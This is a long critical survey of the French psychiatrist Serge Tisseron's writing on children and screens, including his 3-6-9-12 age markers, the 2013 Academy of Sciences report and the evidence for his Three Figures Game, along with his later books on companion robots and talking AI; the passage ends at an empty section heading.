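# Criticisms of Serge Tisseron's writing on screens, robots and AI, and the replies to them

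## What Tisseron has argued about screens, robots and talking machines

Serge Tisseron is a French psychiatrist and psychoanalyst and a member of France's Academy of Technologies. He has written about forty books, according to *Les IA sont plus dangereuses que les écrans et les réseaux sociaux* (2026), an interview in the magazine Élucid. Many of them examine how screens, and more recently talking machines, affect the people who live with them. Critics have attacked this work from two opposite sides, and their objections are easier to follow when his positions are presented in chronological order.

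### The petition against television for babies

Two television channels for children aged six months to three years reached France, Baby TV in 2005 and Baby First in October 2007. That same October, Tisseron launched a petition to ban such channels. He gave his reasons in *Les dangers de la télé pour les bébés* (2008), a booklet for people who work with families.

Tisseron's case against baby television channels is partly commercial. The channels carried no advertising and presented themselves as a service to parents, but he expected them to profit from spin-off goods. A baby who can barely speak can still recognise a cartoon squirrel on a biscuit packet and throw a tantrum until someone buys it. His other argument is that babies learn by moving about and handling things, and by trading gestures, faces and noises with an adult who is looking at them. Following the psychiatrist Daniel Stern,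 he thinks empathy begins in those exchanges. A television offers none of this, whatever is on, so he objects to the screen more than to the programmes.

Much of the booklet answers one interview that the psychologist Michaël Stora gave to the magazine *Elle* in December 2007. Stora defended the programmes as simple, short, free of violence and better for a baby to watch than the evening news. Tisseron replied that no family will give up the evening news for a baby channel, so the baby will watch the adults' television with them and then get "its own" television as well. Stora also called television an ally for parents who come home exhausted. Tisseron answered that by then the child has probably already spent much of the day in front of a set at a nanny's or a grandparent's. He is less consistent about the research. He writes at one point that the few existing studies "seem to indicate"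 that the programmes do not suit babies, and a few pages later that the only experiments to date prove that television harms their learning.

The authorities acted within a year. In April 2008 the health ministry advised against any television before the age of three, whatever the programme, according to a ministerial reply in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. In July the broadcasting regulator banned channels under French jurisdiction from airing programmes made specifically for under-threes. Foreign channels could remain available, but their distributors in France had to inform subscribers of the regulator's position, according to the Assemblée nationale. The regulator also committed to a yearly campaign to tell the public that no television programme suits very young children, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported.

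It is hard to say how much of this the petition caused. *Du bon usage des écrans chez les enfants* (2011), a press release from AFPA, an association of French community paediatricians, credits the petition with uniting the early-childhood professions and contributing to a compulsory on-screen warning in November 2008. But AFPA was promoting Tisseron's advice at the time. Many other psychiatrists had also called for a moratorium on the channels, according to a deputy's question in the Assemblée nationale.

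### A favourable book about games and online life

Tisseron's *Virtuel, mon amour*, also published in 2008, takes a more favourable view of digital life than the petition might suggest. It argues that digital life has opened a new era in how people meet and grow up, and that when someone gets into trouble online, the cause usually lies offline, most often in the family. Trémel's (2008) long review, *Serge Tisseron, Virtuel, mon amour*, summarises this argument before criticising it. Tisseron holds that teenagers who chat or play role-playing games online get a social education there, and may even find a substitute family if their own is failing them. He also finds some good in war games such as *Call of Duty*, which he thinks help keep a collective memory alive between generations.

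He does not treat all play as healthy. As Trémel reports it, the book sorts players into three groups:

- People with a well-structured personality can use games almost as therapy for themselves, and generally need no treatment.
- Others play to soothe a wounded self-image. Their play comes closer to addiction, but they are still looking for meaning in it, and they need some care.
- A last group seeks only excitement, much as a drug user does, and belongs with specialised services.

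Tisseron treats television more harshly than video games. He writes of its "horrors" and their effect on young people in gangs, while in his account video game images help players rebuild themselves. Trémel wondered whether this simply reduced the message to the medium. The petition and the book are still compatible, since the petition is about babies in front of a television and the book is mostly about adolescents and adults who act on the images they see.

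### The 3-6-9-12 advice

The advice that made Tisseron known to French parents grew out of the petition. In his 2013 booklet *Grandir avec les écrans*, he dates the idea to 2007. He thought "No TV before three" offered far too little to parents who also wanted to know when to buy a console or a phone. He devised the 3-6-9-12 rule in 2008, and AFPA, which then had more than 1,600 members, adopted it in 2011. His early poster, *3-6-9-12 Apprivoiser les écrans et grandir*, has four lines, which appear below with the reasons he gave there and in related texts.

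| Wording on the poster | In English | Tisseron's reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Pas de TV avant 3 ans" | No TV before age 3 | Small children build their sense of space through the senses, and their sense of time through stories and books |
| "Pas de console de jeu personnelle avant 6 ans" | No personal games console before age 6 | At this age solitary play soon turns repetitive and compulsive |
| "Internet après 9 ans" | Internet after age 9 | Children must first be able to tell private from public, and to see that others may have a different point of view |
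| "Les réseaux sociaux après 12 ans" | Social networks after age 12 | Children are starting to break away from the family's points of reference |

Only the first two lines are phrased as prohibitions, although people usually describe all four that way. *« 3-6-9-12 » et au delà* (Tisseron, 2017) does give four prohibitions: no screen before three, no personal console before six, no Internet even with an adult before nine, and no Internet alone before twelve or the start of secondary school. This version replaces the poster's "TV" with "screen", and its last step concerns going online alone rather than social networks.

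The change from "TV" to "screen" matters most. The back of the poster allows a child under three to use a touch tablet, as a complement to ordinary toys, if an adult plays too. The 2013 booklet sets a limit of ten minutes a day and adds that babies without a tablet do not fall behind in any way. Parents who read only "no screen" would therefore have got different instructions from those who read the small print. Tisseron has since reworded the advice again.

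The ages come largely from the school calendar. Tisseron acknowledges that cognitive psychology divides childhood at two, six and twelve, but says he wanted ages that parents would remember because something changes in the child's life: nursery school at three, primary school at six, secondary school at about twelve. He chose nine as the age when a child has mastered reading and writing. For the first threshold he cites the American Academy of Pediatrics, which since 1999 had advised against television for children under two, a year below his own limit.

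Tisseron recommends limits on screen time, but much of his advice aims at self-regulation, a child's learned ability to limit their own screen use. He defines education as teaching children to protect and direct themselves. A seven-year-old who has half an hour of cartoons a day, chooses when to watch them and switches the set off at the end is practising self-regulation. If a parent switches the set off every evening, the child watches just as little but learns much less about stopping. Tisseron also tells parents never to forbid a programme on the grounds that the child is too small for it, because a child who wants to be big will hurry to watch it.

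In *Grandir avec les écrans*, Tisseron also explicitly places himself between "technophobes", who blame screens for everything from bad marks to split personalities, and "technolaters", who want every primary school pupil to have a tablet. He thinks both are wrong, because screens are a fine support for discovery when used well, the fault lies in bad use, and stigmatising them would be as absurd as idealising them. In the same year, he and three others co-wrote *L'enfant et les écrans*, an opinion of France's Académie des sciences.

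### Robots and machines that talk

Tisseron's *Le jour où mon robot m'aimera* (2015) turns from what children watch to what machines detect about their owners. It argues that connected objects already detect people's reactions, adapt to them and sometimes steer their choices without their knowledge, and that some of these objects will soon look human, read emotions and speak. The subtitle, *Vers l'empathie artificielle*, names the book's central idea, artificial empathy, which means that a machine detects human emotions and simulates a fitting response without feeling anything. For example, a companion robot in a care home might detect that a resident's voice is shaking, lower its own voice and offer to call her daughter.

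Tisseron worries that people will know robots only simulate feelings and still forget it. In an interview with Université Paris Cité, he predicted that robots would long remain "machines for simulating", and that many people would still be unable to help believing that robots had feelings. He thinks the illusion does little damage as long as owners remember that the robot has an off switch, but someone who really believes that the robot loves them has lost sight of this. He was blunter in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le psychiatre Serge Tisseron lance l'alerte contre les robots*, where he called the advertising slogan about a robot with empathy a lie and warned that such robots could also spy on their owners constantly.

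*L'emprise insidieuse des machines parlantes* followed in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and focuses on the danger of the machine's voice. Tisseron told Élucid that a machine that talks like a person creates an illusion of human presence, and that people may become as attached to it as to a human being, or more so, and come to depend on it. *Machines maternelles* (2026), subtitled *Quand l'IA prend soin de nous* ("When AI takes care of us"), is about machines that look after their users. In the Élucid interview, published that September, he described AI as opening an "economy of attachment", a business model that profits from the user's emotional bond with the machine, whereas social networks profit mainly from attention. Élucid reports that he wants societies to treat AI as a common good and considers it the most terrifying form of soft power ever invented, a more alarmed judgment than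 any in his writing on video games.

### Too alarmist, or too accommodating

The charge that Tisseron is too alarmist draws on two ideas. The first is moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for public alarm out of proportion to the harm a group or practice does. Cordier, a specialist in information science, and Erhel, a psychologist, retell Cohen's example (2023). Two groups of British youths, the Mods and the Rockers, fought in the seaside town of Clacton. The press exaggerated the fights into a sign of national decline, and tougher policing and new laws followed. Cohen called the people who lead the denunciation "moral entrepreneurs" and those who are blamed "folk devils". Pinball is another example. American cities began to ban it in 1936, and in 1942 the mayor of New York had himself shown smashing a machine with a sledgehammer.

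Cordier and Erhel think that French talk about screens works the same way. They found that 782 of 917 articles (85%) on children and screens in the national daily press between June 2020 and June 2022 dealt with dangers or risks. They criticize a whole way of talking, which at its most extreme includes insults like "digital cretins", and Tisseron has never written in that style. But they list "no social networks before 16" among the radical solutions that such talk produces, and he is best known for his age limits.

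The second idea is confounding, which happens when a third factor produces a link between two things that do not cause each other. Family income could do this to screens and late speech. In an invented town of 1,000 toddlers, half come from poor families and half from comfortable ones. In the poor families, 400 of the 500 children watch a lot of television, because the flat is small and childcare costs money. One poor child in five speaks late, however much they watch, because parents who work long hours have less time to talk with them. In the comfortable families, only 100 of the 500 children watch a lot, and one in twenty speaks late, also regardless of viewing. Across the whole town, 85 of the 500 heavy viewers speak late, or 17%, compared with 40 of the 500 light viewers, or 8%. Heavy viewing seems to double the risk, even though television has no effect on speech in this example.

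Researchers deal with the problem by comparing children from similar families. In *Risques psychiques et neurodéveloppementaux des écrans*, Franc and Purper-Ouakil (2024) describe a study of more than 57,000 Japanese children that compared television and DVD viewing at ages one and two with a development score a year later. More screen time was still associated with lower scores after the study adjusted for income, the mother's education, siblings, nursery attendance and the family's reading and exercise habits. Income therefore probably doesn't fully explain the association, although researchers can adjust this way only for factors that have been measured. Causation can also run in the other direction. Cordier and Erhel point out that children with attention disorders may turn to video games because games hold their attention.

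Some of those who find the warnings overdone are more concerned about parents than about statistics. In Monod and Raulin's *Faut pas pousser bébé dans les ordis* (2020), a newspaper report that also quotes Tisseron, the sociologist Claude Martin complains, without naming Tisseron, that experts on good parenting feed the anxiety they promise to cure. He also sees class contempt in some criticism of screen use. The psychologist Missonnier (2022) blames the media for prolonging a "war of experts" because they prefer a fight between "for" and "against" to a more complicated discussion.

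Critics who make the opposite charge, that Tisseron is too accommodating, do name him. Trémel made a mild version of this charge in 2008, arguing that in *Virtuel, mon amour* Tisseron is indulgent towards middle-class youngsters who surf and play, repeatedly faults their parents, and writes very little about the responsibility of the companies that sell the games. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble group hostile to new technology, has been far harsher. The group wrote that while engineers at Microsoft, Apple, Sony and Google build the machines that enslave us, Tisseron's part is to adapt us to the future they impose.

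## The 2013 Academy of Sciences report and the charge of serving the digital industry

In his review of *Virtuel, mon amour*, Trémel criticized Tisseron for writing almost nothing about the companies and for relying on thin evidence, but did not accuse him of taking anyone's money.

The book relies heavily on case histories. One is about Jocelyne, a 60-year-old woman who recovers some of her youth in a virtual world and this time puts her career and her conquests ahead of marriage. Trémel could not tell whether such cases came from a scientific survey or from a private practice. The difference matters because Tisseron uses them to argue that trouble online usually starts in the family. People who consult a psychiatrist already have troubles, often family ones, so their cases are weak evidence about families who never consult one.

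Tisseron also writes as if everybody lived this way. He asks which of us has never gone online to chase away a painful thought. Trémel answered with a 2006 survey by CREDOC, a French research centre on living conditions, in which 62% of people aged 15 to 25 had the internet at home, but only 16% of people with no diploma or just a primary school certificate did. Tisseron described most teenagers as running one blog after another, but in surveys only about 20% had any blog, counting dormant ones. Home access has spread enormously since then, so the CREDOC figures are out of date, but they were a fair objection to a book published in 2008.

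The charge of class bias is harder to check. Trémel contrasted the book's indulgence towards middle-class players with its portrayal of young people from poor estates as gangs and a danger to social order. Tisseron proposed therapeutic "correctives" for them, starting in nursery school. On the manufacturers, Trémel granted that Tisseron mentions the addictive pull of rewards in games, but doubted that parents with little schooling could sort good products from bad. He also thought Tisseron's list of skills young people learn online repeated the industry's publicity. These criticisms concern what Tisseron chose to write, and Trémel offers no evidence of a link to any company. He also credits Tisseron with a gift for popularising and a refusal to stigmatise the young people in the book.

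### What the Academy report advises

Five years later, Tisseron had the backing of the Academy of Sciences. He wrote *L'enfant et les écrans* with Jean-François Bach, an immunologist and the Academy's permanent secretary; Olivier Houdé, a developmental psychologist; and Pierre Léna, an astrophysicist (Bach, Houdé et al., 2013). They delivered the opinion on 17 January 2013, addressed it to nine ministers, and published it in print in March.

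Bach and colleagues judge television and tablets differently for children under two. They write that all studies show television and DVDs have no benefit for babies and may lead to weight gain, late speech, poor concentration and a passive attitude to the world. They say doctors should not hesitate to ask parents whether there is a television in the child's bedroom. They write that touch tablets "can be useful" to a baby's sensory and motor development if a parent, grandparent or older child plays along. The tablet is then one object to explore among soft toys, wooden blocks and rattles. They call it the format closest to a baby's intelligence, but warn that it can crowd out other activities.

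They also reject the word "addiction". They write that no study yet establishes that screen addiction exists in the accepted sense, which involves withdrawal and a risk of relapse. A child who becomes irritable when a parent takes away the console is reacting to the interruption, and the irritability usually passes quickly. They add that an addicted adult has lost impulse control, whereas a teenager is still developing it. They still think excess can be harmful, and that a teenager who uses a screen to hide from a bereavement, a divorce or the onset of depression may need help.

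A games company would understandably like that passage. But Le Heuzey and colleagues had reached the same conclusion a year earlier in a paper for the Academy of Medicine, and the World Health Organization did not add gaming disorder to its classification of diseases until 2019.

The education they propose aims mainly at self-regulation. They want schools to teach children how their own brains respond to screens, beginning with simple experiments in the last year of nursery school. They also want adults to keep their authority, and call parental-control software "necessary but insufficient" and clear rules on teenagers' gaming and internet time indispensable.

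The report asks much less of companies. Only two of its 26 recommendations ask anything of the industry. One favours a ban on advertising in children's programmes, and the other calls on publishers, creators and broadcasters to respond energetically to screen violence. The introduction also calls for regulation of what companies sell. Elsewhere, the report proposes a label to tell parents what a video game teaches, which an independent body would award and the Academy could guarantee. The working group heard twelve experts, including a researcher at the games publisher Ubisoft, but this does not show that Ubisoft shaped the conclusions.

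### The objections of February and April 2013

In early February, Le Monde published an article titled (in translation) "Leaving children in front of screens is harmful". It was signed by Michel Desmurget, a neuroscientist at the medical research institute Inserm who later argued his case in a book; Laurent Bègue, a professor of social psychology; and Bruno Harlé, a child psychiatrist. In *L'enfant et les écrans* (2013), a review from France's national centre for children's literature (CNLJ), Christa Delahaye sums up their objection as a lack of rigour in the Academy's method.

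The title alone shows no great disagreement about babies and television, since Bach and colleagues also advise against letting babies watch it. The objection about method is a serious one when it comes to tablets. The passages that recommend tablets for babies cite research on how infants reason, on their brain activity when they hear speech, and on videos that fail to teach them words, but no study in which a baby learned anything from a tablet. The iPad had been on sale for less than three years, so there was probably little to cite. Still, "can be useful" is an extrapolation from what babies can do in general, and Bach and colleagues printed it next to advice on television that was supported by studies.

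In a later joint appeal, the Académie nationale de médecine, Académie des sciences and Académie des technologies (2019) wrote that the spread of digital technology had harmful effects that caused great concern. They advised against giving children under three access to any kind of screen when they are alone, according to Le Quotidien du médecin's *Écrans : trois sociétés savantes exhortent les parents à accompagner leurs enfants*. In the same article, Tisseron illustrated the American paediatricians' position with a maxim: since you cannot forbid screens, accompany your children. The 2013 report had already called for someone to be with the baby, so the 2019 appeal differed more in tone than in practical advice.

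Enjeux e-médias, a media education association, made a more political case on the Nouvel Observateur's website. Les idées en mouvement's *Un rapport néolibéral qui confond éducation et autorégulation* (2013) reproduces the main extracts. Some of its objections are practical. A tablet also gives access to television, so the contrast between passive television and interactive tablets fails. The advice also assumes that a parent or grandparent is always there to play, when families probably more often hand over a tablet to keep a child busy alone.

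The association's larger claim was that "self-regulation" comes from neoliberal ideology, which sees state intervention as a disturbance of the market and leaves users and companies to regulate themselves. It argued that teaching self-regulation to five-year-olds turns school into a way for the state to avoid acting. This argument relies too heavily on a word that has two meanings. Bach and colleagues use it in Tisseron's sense, for a skill that a parent can teach a child while still wanting a ban on advertising aimed at that child, and their report favours both the teaching and the ban.

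Two of the association's factual claims do not match the print edition. It wrote that the word "protection" never appears and that no recommendation addresses the industry, but the printed text calls the protection of children necessary, and its last recommendation directly addresses publishers and broadcasters. But Enjeux e-médias was judging the January version, and the authors may have revised the wording by March. Tisseron may also have invited the complaint. *Les enfants doivent apprendre à s'autoréguler*, an account of the launch in Le Quotidien du médecin, reports that a psychiatrist urged people to stop seeing children as "little beings to protect" and to treat them as partners. The psychiatrist was evidently Tisseron, the only one among the four authors.

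Enjeux e-médias also counted 26 citations of Tisseron, more than of any other author. These self-citations matter because the report promotes two of his own inventions, the 3-6-9-12 markers and a role-play called the Three Figures Game. According to the association, the game had never been solidly evaluated. The self-citations are not evidence that he worked for Sony.

### The evidence for the Three Figures Game

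The game is named after three roles that recur in television stories and playground games, which are the aggressor, the victim and the righter of wrongs. Tisseron thinks that small children who watch a lot of confusing television cling to one of these roles, and that playing all three can make them less attached to it. A teacher takes half a class and reminds the children that, as in the theatre, they only pretend to hit. The children suggest scenes, often from something they have seen on a screen, and agree on one. Volunteers act it out, then swap places until each has played every part. At the end they talk about what they enjoyed or found difficult.

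An evaluation did exist in 2013. In *Le jeu de rôle à l'école maternelle*, Tisseron (2008) reported a trial in nursery schools in Paris and two of its suburbs, with 63 children in classes that played the game and 78 in control classes. Psychologists tested the children in October 2007 and June 2008. They showed each child six pictures of young animals in scenes of conflict, disobedience or suffering, and noted which animal the child identified with.

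Overall, the two groups did not develop differently to a significant degree. The differences appeared on the picture that each child liked least:

| Result on the least-liked picture | Game classes | Control classes |
|---|---|---|
| Children who changed role over the year | 90% | 77% |
| Still aggressor or victim in June, among those who began as either | 2 of 25 | 8 of 21 |
| Identified with a fearful or fleeing figure, October | 14 of 63 | 14 of 78 |
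| Identified with a fearful or fleeing figure, June | 22 of 63 | 13 of 78 |

Tisseron suggests that a disliked picture brings painful situations to mind, which is plausible, but he offers this explanation for a result he already had. His p-values for these differences range from about 0.02 to 0.03, so if the game had no effect, differences this large would occur by chance two or three times in a hundred. With six pictures and several ways of choosing among them, there were many possible comparisons in which such a difference could appear by chance.

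It is also questionable whether the move towards fleeing figures counts as success. Tisseron treats it as healthy disengagement from conflict, yet his own scoring category for it is "passive-fearful-flight". The teachers reported calmer playgrounds and more mixing between boys and girls, but they were not neutral observers, since they had volunteered for the trial and ran the sessions themselves. Tisseron also designed the game, led the study and wrote it up.

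Enjeux e-médias was therefore right that the evaluation was not solid, though the extracts do not mention the 2008 trial. Bach and colleagues, by contrast, overstate the evidence when they cite the game as an example of violence-prevention programmes whose effectiveness "has been demonstrated".

A later study, *Violence interpersonnelle et empathie. Prévention par une recherche-action en milieu scolaire* (2020), used standard rating scales. It followed 45 pupils in the last two years of a primary school near Marseille who played the game for a school year, and 60 controls at another school. Empathy scores changed only among the pupils who played. Self-esteem did not change in either group. Alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising and describing one's own feelings, fell only in the control school, although the game is meant to help pupils put feelings into words.

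The two schools also started with different empathy scores and ended level. Some of that change may be regression to the mean, and with only one school in each group, nobody can separate the effect of the game from everything else that happened at each school that year. The result is mildly encouraging about empathy, but it doesn't show whether the game achieves its purpose of preventing violence, because none of the three scales measured violence.

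Schools have taken up the game much faster than researchers have tested it. *Le Jeu des Trois Figures*, a training brochure on the site of the Académie de Grenoble, a regional education authority, describes the game's effects as "demonstrated" and mentions thousands of trained teachers. It also says that the Paris education authority chose the game for its anti-bullying programme in 2022 and that the ministry recommended it in 2023. Éduscol, the ministry's site for teachers, lists the game among several methods in a trial of empathy lessons that drew about 1,200 applications for 100 places. Schools applied for the lessons in general, so the number shows little about the game. The brochure also lists the 2013 Academy report among the game's official supporters but doesn't mention that the game's inventor co-wrote the report.

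### The pamphlet and the declared interests

In December 2013, Pièces et main d'œuvre made the accusation personal in a leaflet against a talk on video games that Tisseron was giving in Grenoble. Its title, *Serge Tisseron, commis voyageur de l'industrie numérique*, calls him a travelling salesman for the digital industry, and a line above it names Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo.

The group's evidence is quotations, most of them sourced. Tisseron had praised video games for developing children's visual skills and taste for strategy, and had written in 2001 that children needed to get used to machines that are partly like people. The most damaging quotation comes from a 2002 book, *Les bienfaits des images*, in which he compared a baby's play with the remote control to a game of hiding and showing, and said parents were wrong to stop their "baby zapper". Five years later he was petitioning against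 television for babies. The quotation fairly calls his consistency into question, but the leaflet leaves out the petition, which doesn't fit its portrayal of him as a salesman.

The rest is insinuation. Pièces et main d'œuvre wrote that Tisseron serves the industry and profits from the damage it does, and spelled his name with extra s's to make him hiss like the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The leaflet mentions no fee, contract or post, and Nintendo appears only in the title. A passage on Silicon Valley executives who pay for screen-free schools has no bearing on Tisseron. The leaflet does make one serious argument, that advice on living with screens helps to make them acceptable, whether or not the industry pays the person who gives it.

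There is some information about money, though from much later. Tisseron (2025), in *Déclaration de liens et conflits d'intérêts*, lists his interests on the subject of children and screens from September 2020 to September 2025. He declares:

- royalties on four of his own books, including the 3-6-9-12 guide;
- work on five books by other people or collective works, as adviser, preface writer or contributor;
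- 25 paid talks for public, semi-public or non-profit bodies;
- three paid talks to company staff, at the software firm Oracle and at Audiens in 2022, and at the bank CA Indosuez in 2024;
- no shares in digital, educational or medical companies.

He also says he receives nothing for presiding over the 3-6-9-12 association or sitting on the Conseil national du numérique, the government's advisory council on digital affairs.

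If the list is complete, no console maker or games publisher paid him for work on children and screens in those five years. One talk to employees of Oracle, a large technology company, about their children is a weak link to the industry. The royalties are a more obvious interest, and they depend on parents who worry about screens rather than on console sales.

The declaration provides no information about 2008 or 2013, when Trémel, Enjeux e-médias and Pièces et main d'œuvre were writing. It gives no amounts, relies on Tisseron's own word, and does not mention the Three Figures Game. A list of fees also could not answer the complaint made by Trémel and Enjeux e-médias, which was that Tisseron asks a great deal of parents and children and little of the companies.

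## The 3-6-9-12 markers: doubts about the evidence and changes to the advice

The 3-6-9-12 markers depend mostly on parents, who have to refuse the console and switch off the television. Some critics think Tisseron should not give families age limits at all, while others think his limits are far too low.

### Directives for anxious parents

Sylvain Missonnier, a professor of clinical psychology who once co-wrote with Tisseron, criticises the markers in *Vertiges et vertus de l'usage des écrans chez l'enfant* (2022), the slides of a lecture. He argues that heated polemics, clinical urgency and the precautionary principle have together produced "moral catastrophism". One result is what he calls *yakafaucon*, a French joke word for people who think every problem has an easy answer ("you only have to...", "we must..."), and his "paradigmatic example" of it is 3-6-9-12. Another is alarmist caricature,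 for which his example is Michel Desmurget, the neuroscientist who had attacked the 2013 Academy report.

The pairing is odd because Tisseron and Desmurget disagree about most practical questions. Missonnier advises accompanying children, talking with them about what they watch and training parents, which is close to Tisseron's advice. He differs from Tisseron in wanting to know what role the screen plays in a particular family, whereas an age limit gives every family the same instruction.

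He illustrates this with Victor, a boy of three and a half who had eaten only in front of a tablet since his sister's birth. His parents sought help because he had bitten her. In the sessions his mother talked about her guilt at not having breastfed him and her fear that formula milk had poisoned him. His father, recently promoted, had been helping less at home. By the fifth session Victor was eating without the tablet, and his father had started telling him stories. A ban on tablets at meals would not have addressed these family difficulties. It might also have got Victor eating without one, but a single case can't show whether it would have. Tisseron does not seem to have answered Missonnier in print.

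In an interview that ran alongside Monod and Raulin's article in Libération, the sociologist Claude Martin describes parents as caught between promoters of the digital revolution and guardians of their children's "neuronal temple". If the child does badly despite all the good advice, he says, the parents get the blame. He wants public authorities to take up the problem, starting with the education system. Martin does not name Tisseron. His criticism applies to the markers insofar as they are advice to individual households, but it applies equally to almost any parenting guide.

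His charge of class contempt is harder to assess. Slides from the Université de Genève describe a study of 12,558 children whose daily screen time averaged 56 minutes at age two and 1 hour 34 minutes at five and a half. Screen time was higher in families of immigrant origin and where the mother had less schooling, so these families would have to change more to follow advice to cut it. That is a good reason to offer them help along with the advice, but it doesn't show that the people giving the advice despise them.

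Cordier and Erhel, whose work on moral panic covers the whole French debate, do not name Tisseron in their introduction either. Their most relevant objection is to "screen time" as a measure. Researchers usually ask parents to estimate it from memory, and the total lumps together a video call, a maths game and three hours of cartoons. Cordier and Erhel would prefer advice on particular activities. The markers partly meet this objection, since they distinguish between television, consoles and the internet.

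The paediatricians of AFPA endorsed the rule in 2011 and still defended it in *L'AFPA et les écrans* (2023), which calls it strict but credits it with giving parents clear ages. Four numbers are easier for parents to remember than a list of activities and conditions.

### What the evidence supports at each age

The case for caution is strongest for the youngest children. Monod and Raulin report a consensus on keeping babies away from screens, even though Jonathan Bernard, an epidemiologist at Inserm, told them that most of the studies were of average quality or worse. The child psychiatrist Bruno Falissard explains that babies need human interaction, above all with their parents, and that replacing this with a screen gets in the way of learning.

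The large Japanese cohort study, which adjusted for family background, supports this, as does a Canadian cohort study of about 2,400 children. In their chapter of Cordier and Erhel's book, the psychologists Grégoire Borst and Nicolas Poirel report that children in the Canadian study who had more screen time at 24 months tended to have poorer motor, cognitive and social development at 36 and 60 months.

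The evidence on attention is much weaker. Borst and Poirel describe an influential American study that linked each hour of television before age three to a 10% higher risk of attention problems at six or seven. The link disappeared when other researchers accounted for the family environment. A later team ran several hundred statistical models on the same data and found the link in fewer than 20% of them.

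What children watch also seems to matter. Borst (2025), in *le cerveau des enfant et ados devant les écrans*, a lecture to AFPA, reported that children who watched *Teletubbies* knew about 10 fewer words at 30 months, while those who watched *Dora the Explorer* knew about 13 more. Parents who choose *Dora* may differ in other ways, so the programmes may not explain the whole difference. Still, the figures count against Tisseron's early position that television is bad for small children whatever they watch.

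France's public health council, the Haut Conseil de la santé publique, reviewed the research in 2020. According to Missonnier, it attributed the possible harm more to factors that accompany screen use, such as diet, inactivity and lost sleep, than to exposure itself. It saw no point in a total ban for children aged three and over unless interaction between parent and child was absent or poor. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the council advised against screens for younger children unless a parent interacted with them. This is close to Tisseron's advice, which also makes an exception for a tablet shared with an adult.

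None of this points specifically to age three. Since 2016 the American Academy of Pediatrics has accepted some good programmes from 18 months if a parent watches too. The World Health Organization advises no screens before two, then at most an hour a day until five. Garret-Gloanec and Pernel (2026), in a presentation for the City of Paris, say the foundations of essential functions are laid before four. Three is a reasonable compromise, but the research is also compatible with other ages.

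Less evidence supports the marker at six, which concerns a personal games console. Neither Tisseron nor his critics seem to cite a study comparing children who got one at five with children who got one at seven. Garret-Gloanec and Pernel place the periods of greatest brain plasticity in early childhood and early adolescence, which gives no special importance to six or nine. Games can also help younger schoolchildren. Borst and Poirel describe an experiment in which children who practised writing letters with a tablet app learned faster than children who used pencil and paper, even when the test was on paper.

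Nine is probably the weakest of the four markers. Tisseron chose it because children can read and write by then, which is a sensible reason to start teaching them about the internet but doesn't show that going online at eight does harm. The contents pages of *3-6-9-12+* (Tisseron, 2024), the latest edition of his guide, give a rough idea of where he finds evidence. In the chapter on the state of knowledge, the part on children under three takes up about fourteen pages, while ages three to six get four pages, six to nine get two, and nine to twelve get less than one.

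The marker at twelve has some support from brain research, since Garret-Gloanec and Pernel date a growth spurt in the regions for planning and emotional control to early adolescence. But if the brain is especially sensitive at that age, that could just as well be a reason to wait longer. The measured effects on teenagers are also small. Borst and Poirel cite a study of more than 300,000 adolescents in which those who spent more time on screens reported lower well-being, but screen time explained only 0.4% of the differences between them (a correlation of about 0.06). They also cite evidence that depression leads to excessive internet use rather than the reverse.

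A recent Scottish study points the same way. Researchers at Edinburgh and Imperial College London used data on 3,786 children and found no consistent link between screens and psychosocial difficulties, according to 24matins' *Temps d'écran chez les enfants, cette étude nuance bien les alertes* (2026). The kind of use mattered more than its length. This weakens the case for judging older children's screen use by how long it lasts, but it doesn't contradict the Japanese and Canadian results, which concern toddlers' development.

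### Damaged retinas and distracted parents

Tisseron sometimes makes claims more firmly than the evidence allows. In an interview with FRM, a French foundation that funds medical research, he said we know that the blue light from LED screens damages the retina, and that small children are especially vulnerable because the lenses in their eyes filter less of it.

*L'enfant, l'adolescent, la famille et les écrans* (2019), a joint appeal by three French academies, said that major studies of possible damage to the retina had so far reached no significant conclusion. The academies shared Tisseron's concern about children's clear lenses, but said there were very few data on such eyes. *Enfants et écrans* (2024), by the presidential Commission écrans, still described the risks to the retina only as "possible". Tisseron presented a plausible hypothesis as fact. His other claim about light, that evening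 screens disturb sleep by acting on the hormone melatonin, is much better supported, and both the academies and the commission warn about lost sleep.

The other claim concerns parents' own smartphone use. Tisseron told Monod and Raulin that using a smartphone in front of a baby causes as much trouble as putting the baby in front of a screen, because the adult speaks in shorter sentences and has a less expressive face.

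The mechanism is credible. The Commission écrans calls it "technoference" and warns that it can affect language and emotional development, particularly before age four. CNAPA (2026), a campaign document for governments, links more use of digital devices in early childhood to poorer attachment between babies and their caregivers. But "as much" compares the size of two effects. Testing that claim would require measuring the same outcome in babies whose parents use phones and in babies who watch screens, and Tisseron cites no such comparison. He was more careful with FRM, saying that parents' phone use "can affect" a child's empathy.

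Monod and Raulin introduce his remark by calling parents "often the first troublemakers". Martin complains in the same newspaper feature that people blame parents for a world full of screens. The two men disagree on this point, though Martin was not answering Tisseron.

### "Virtual autism" and the 2018 article

In 2017 Anne-Lise Ducanda, a doctor in a public mother-and-child health service near Paris, argued in a widely watched YouTube video that excessive screen exposure gives small children disorders similar to autism. This idea became known as "virtual autism". According to e-Enfance's *The dangers of overexposure to screens*, Carole Vanhoutte also warned on French public radio that June about small children who spent up to six or seven hours a day in front of screens.

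Tisseron opposed the alarm, and in February 2018 he and 19 other representatives of associations signed an article in Le Monde, *Enfants face aux écrans, « ne cédons pas à la démagogie »* (Angelergues, Belamich and colleagues, 2018), whose title means "Children and screens: let us not give in to demagogy". Its subheadings stress educational and emotional deprivation, and the need to accompany children. Several signatories led organisations concerned with autism. Another was co-president of the national union of doctors in Ducanda's service, so the dispute was not simply between doctors who saw these children and academics who didn't.

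The signatories' caution about causation has held up. Borst and Poirel wrote in 2023 that no serious scientific data supported the autism claim. Franc and Purper-Ouakil report an association between screens and disorders including autism and attention deficit, which is stronger before age five and in boys. But here too the disorders could lead to the screen use, for example if exhausted parents use a screen to calm a child whose difficulties have already begun.

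Ducanda may still have been right that some toddlers were spending whole days in front of screens and needed help. In 2019 the three academies described such children, "glued" to a screen and furious when someone took it away. They said it was hard to tell whether any harm came from the screen itself or from unsuitable parenting, of which the screen was only one part. They also warned that alarmist campaigns could distract from social problems and the real determinants of mental health.

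That is close to Tisseron's view, but he belongs to one of the three academies, so their support is not entirely independent. The academies also gave separate advice for children under three, from three to ten, and over ten, rather than adopting his four ages.

### The demand for six

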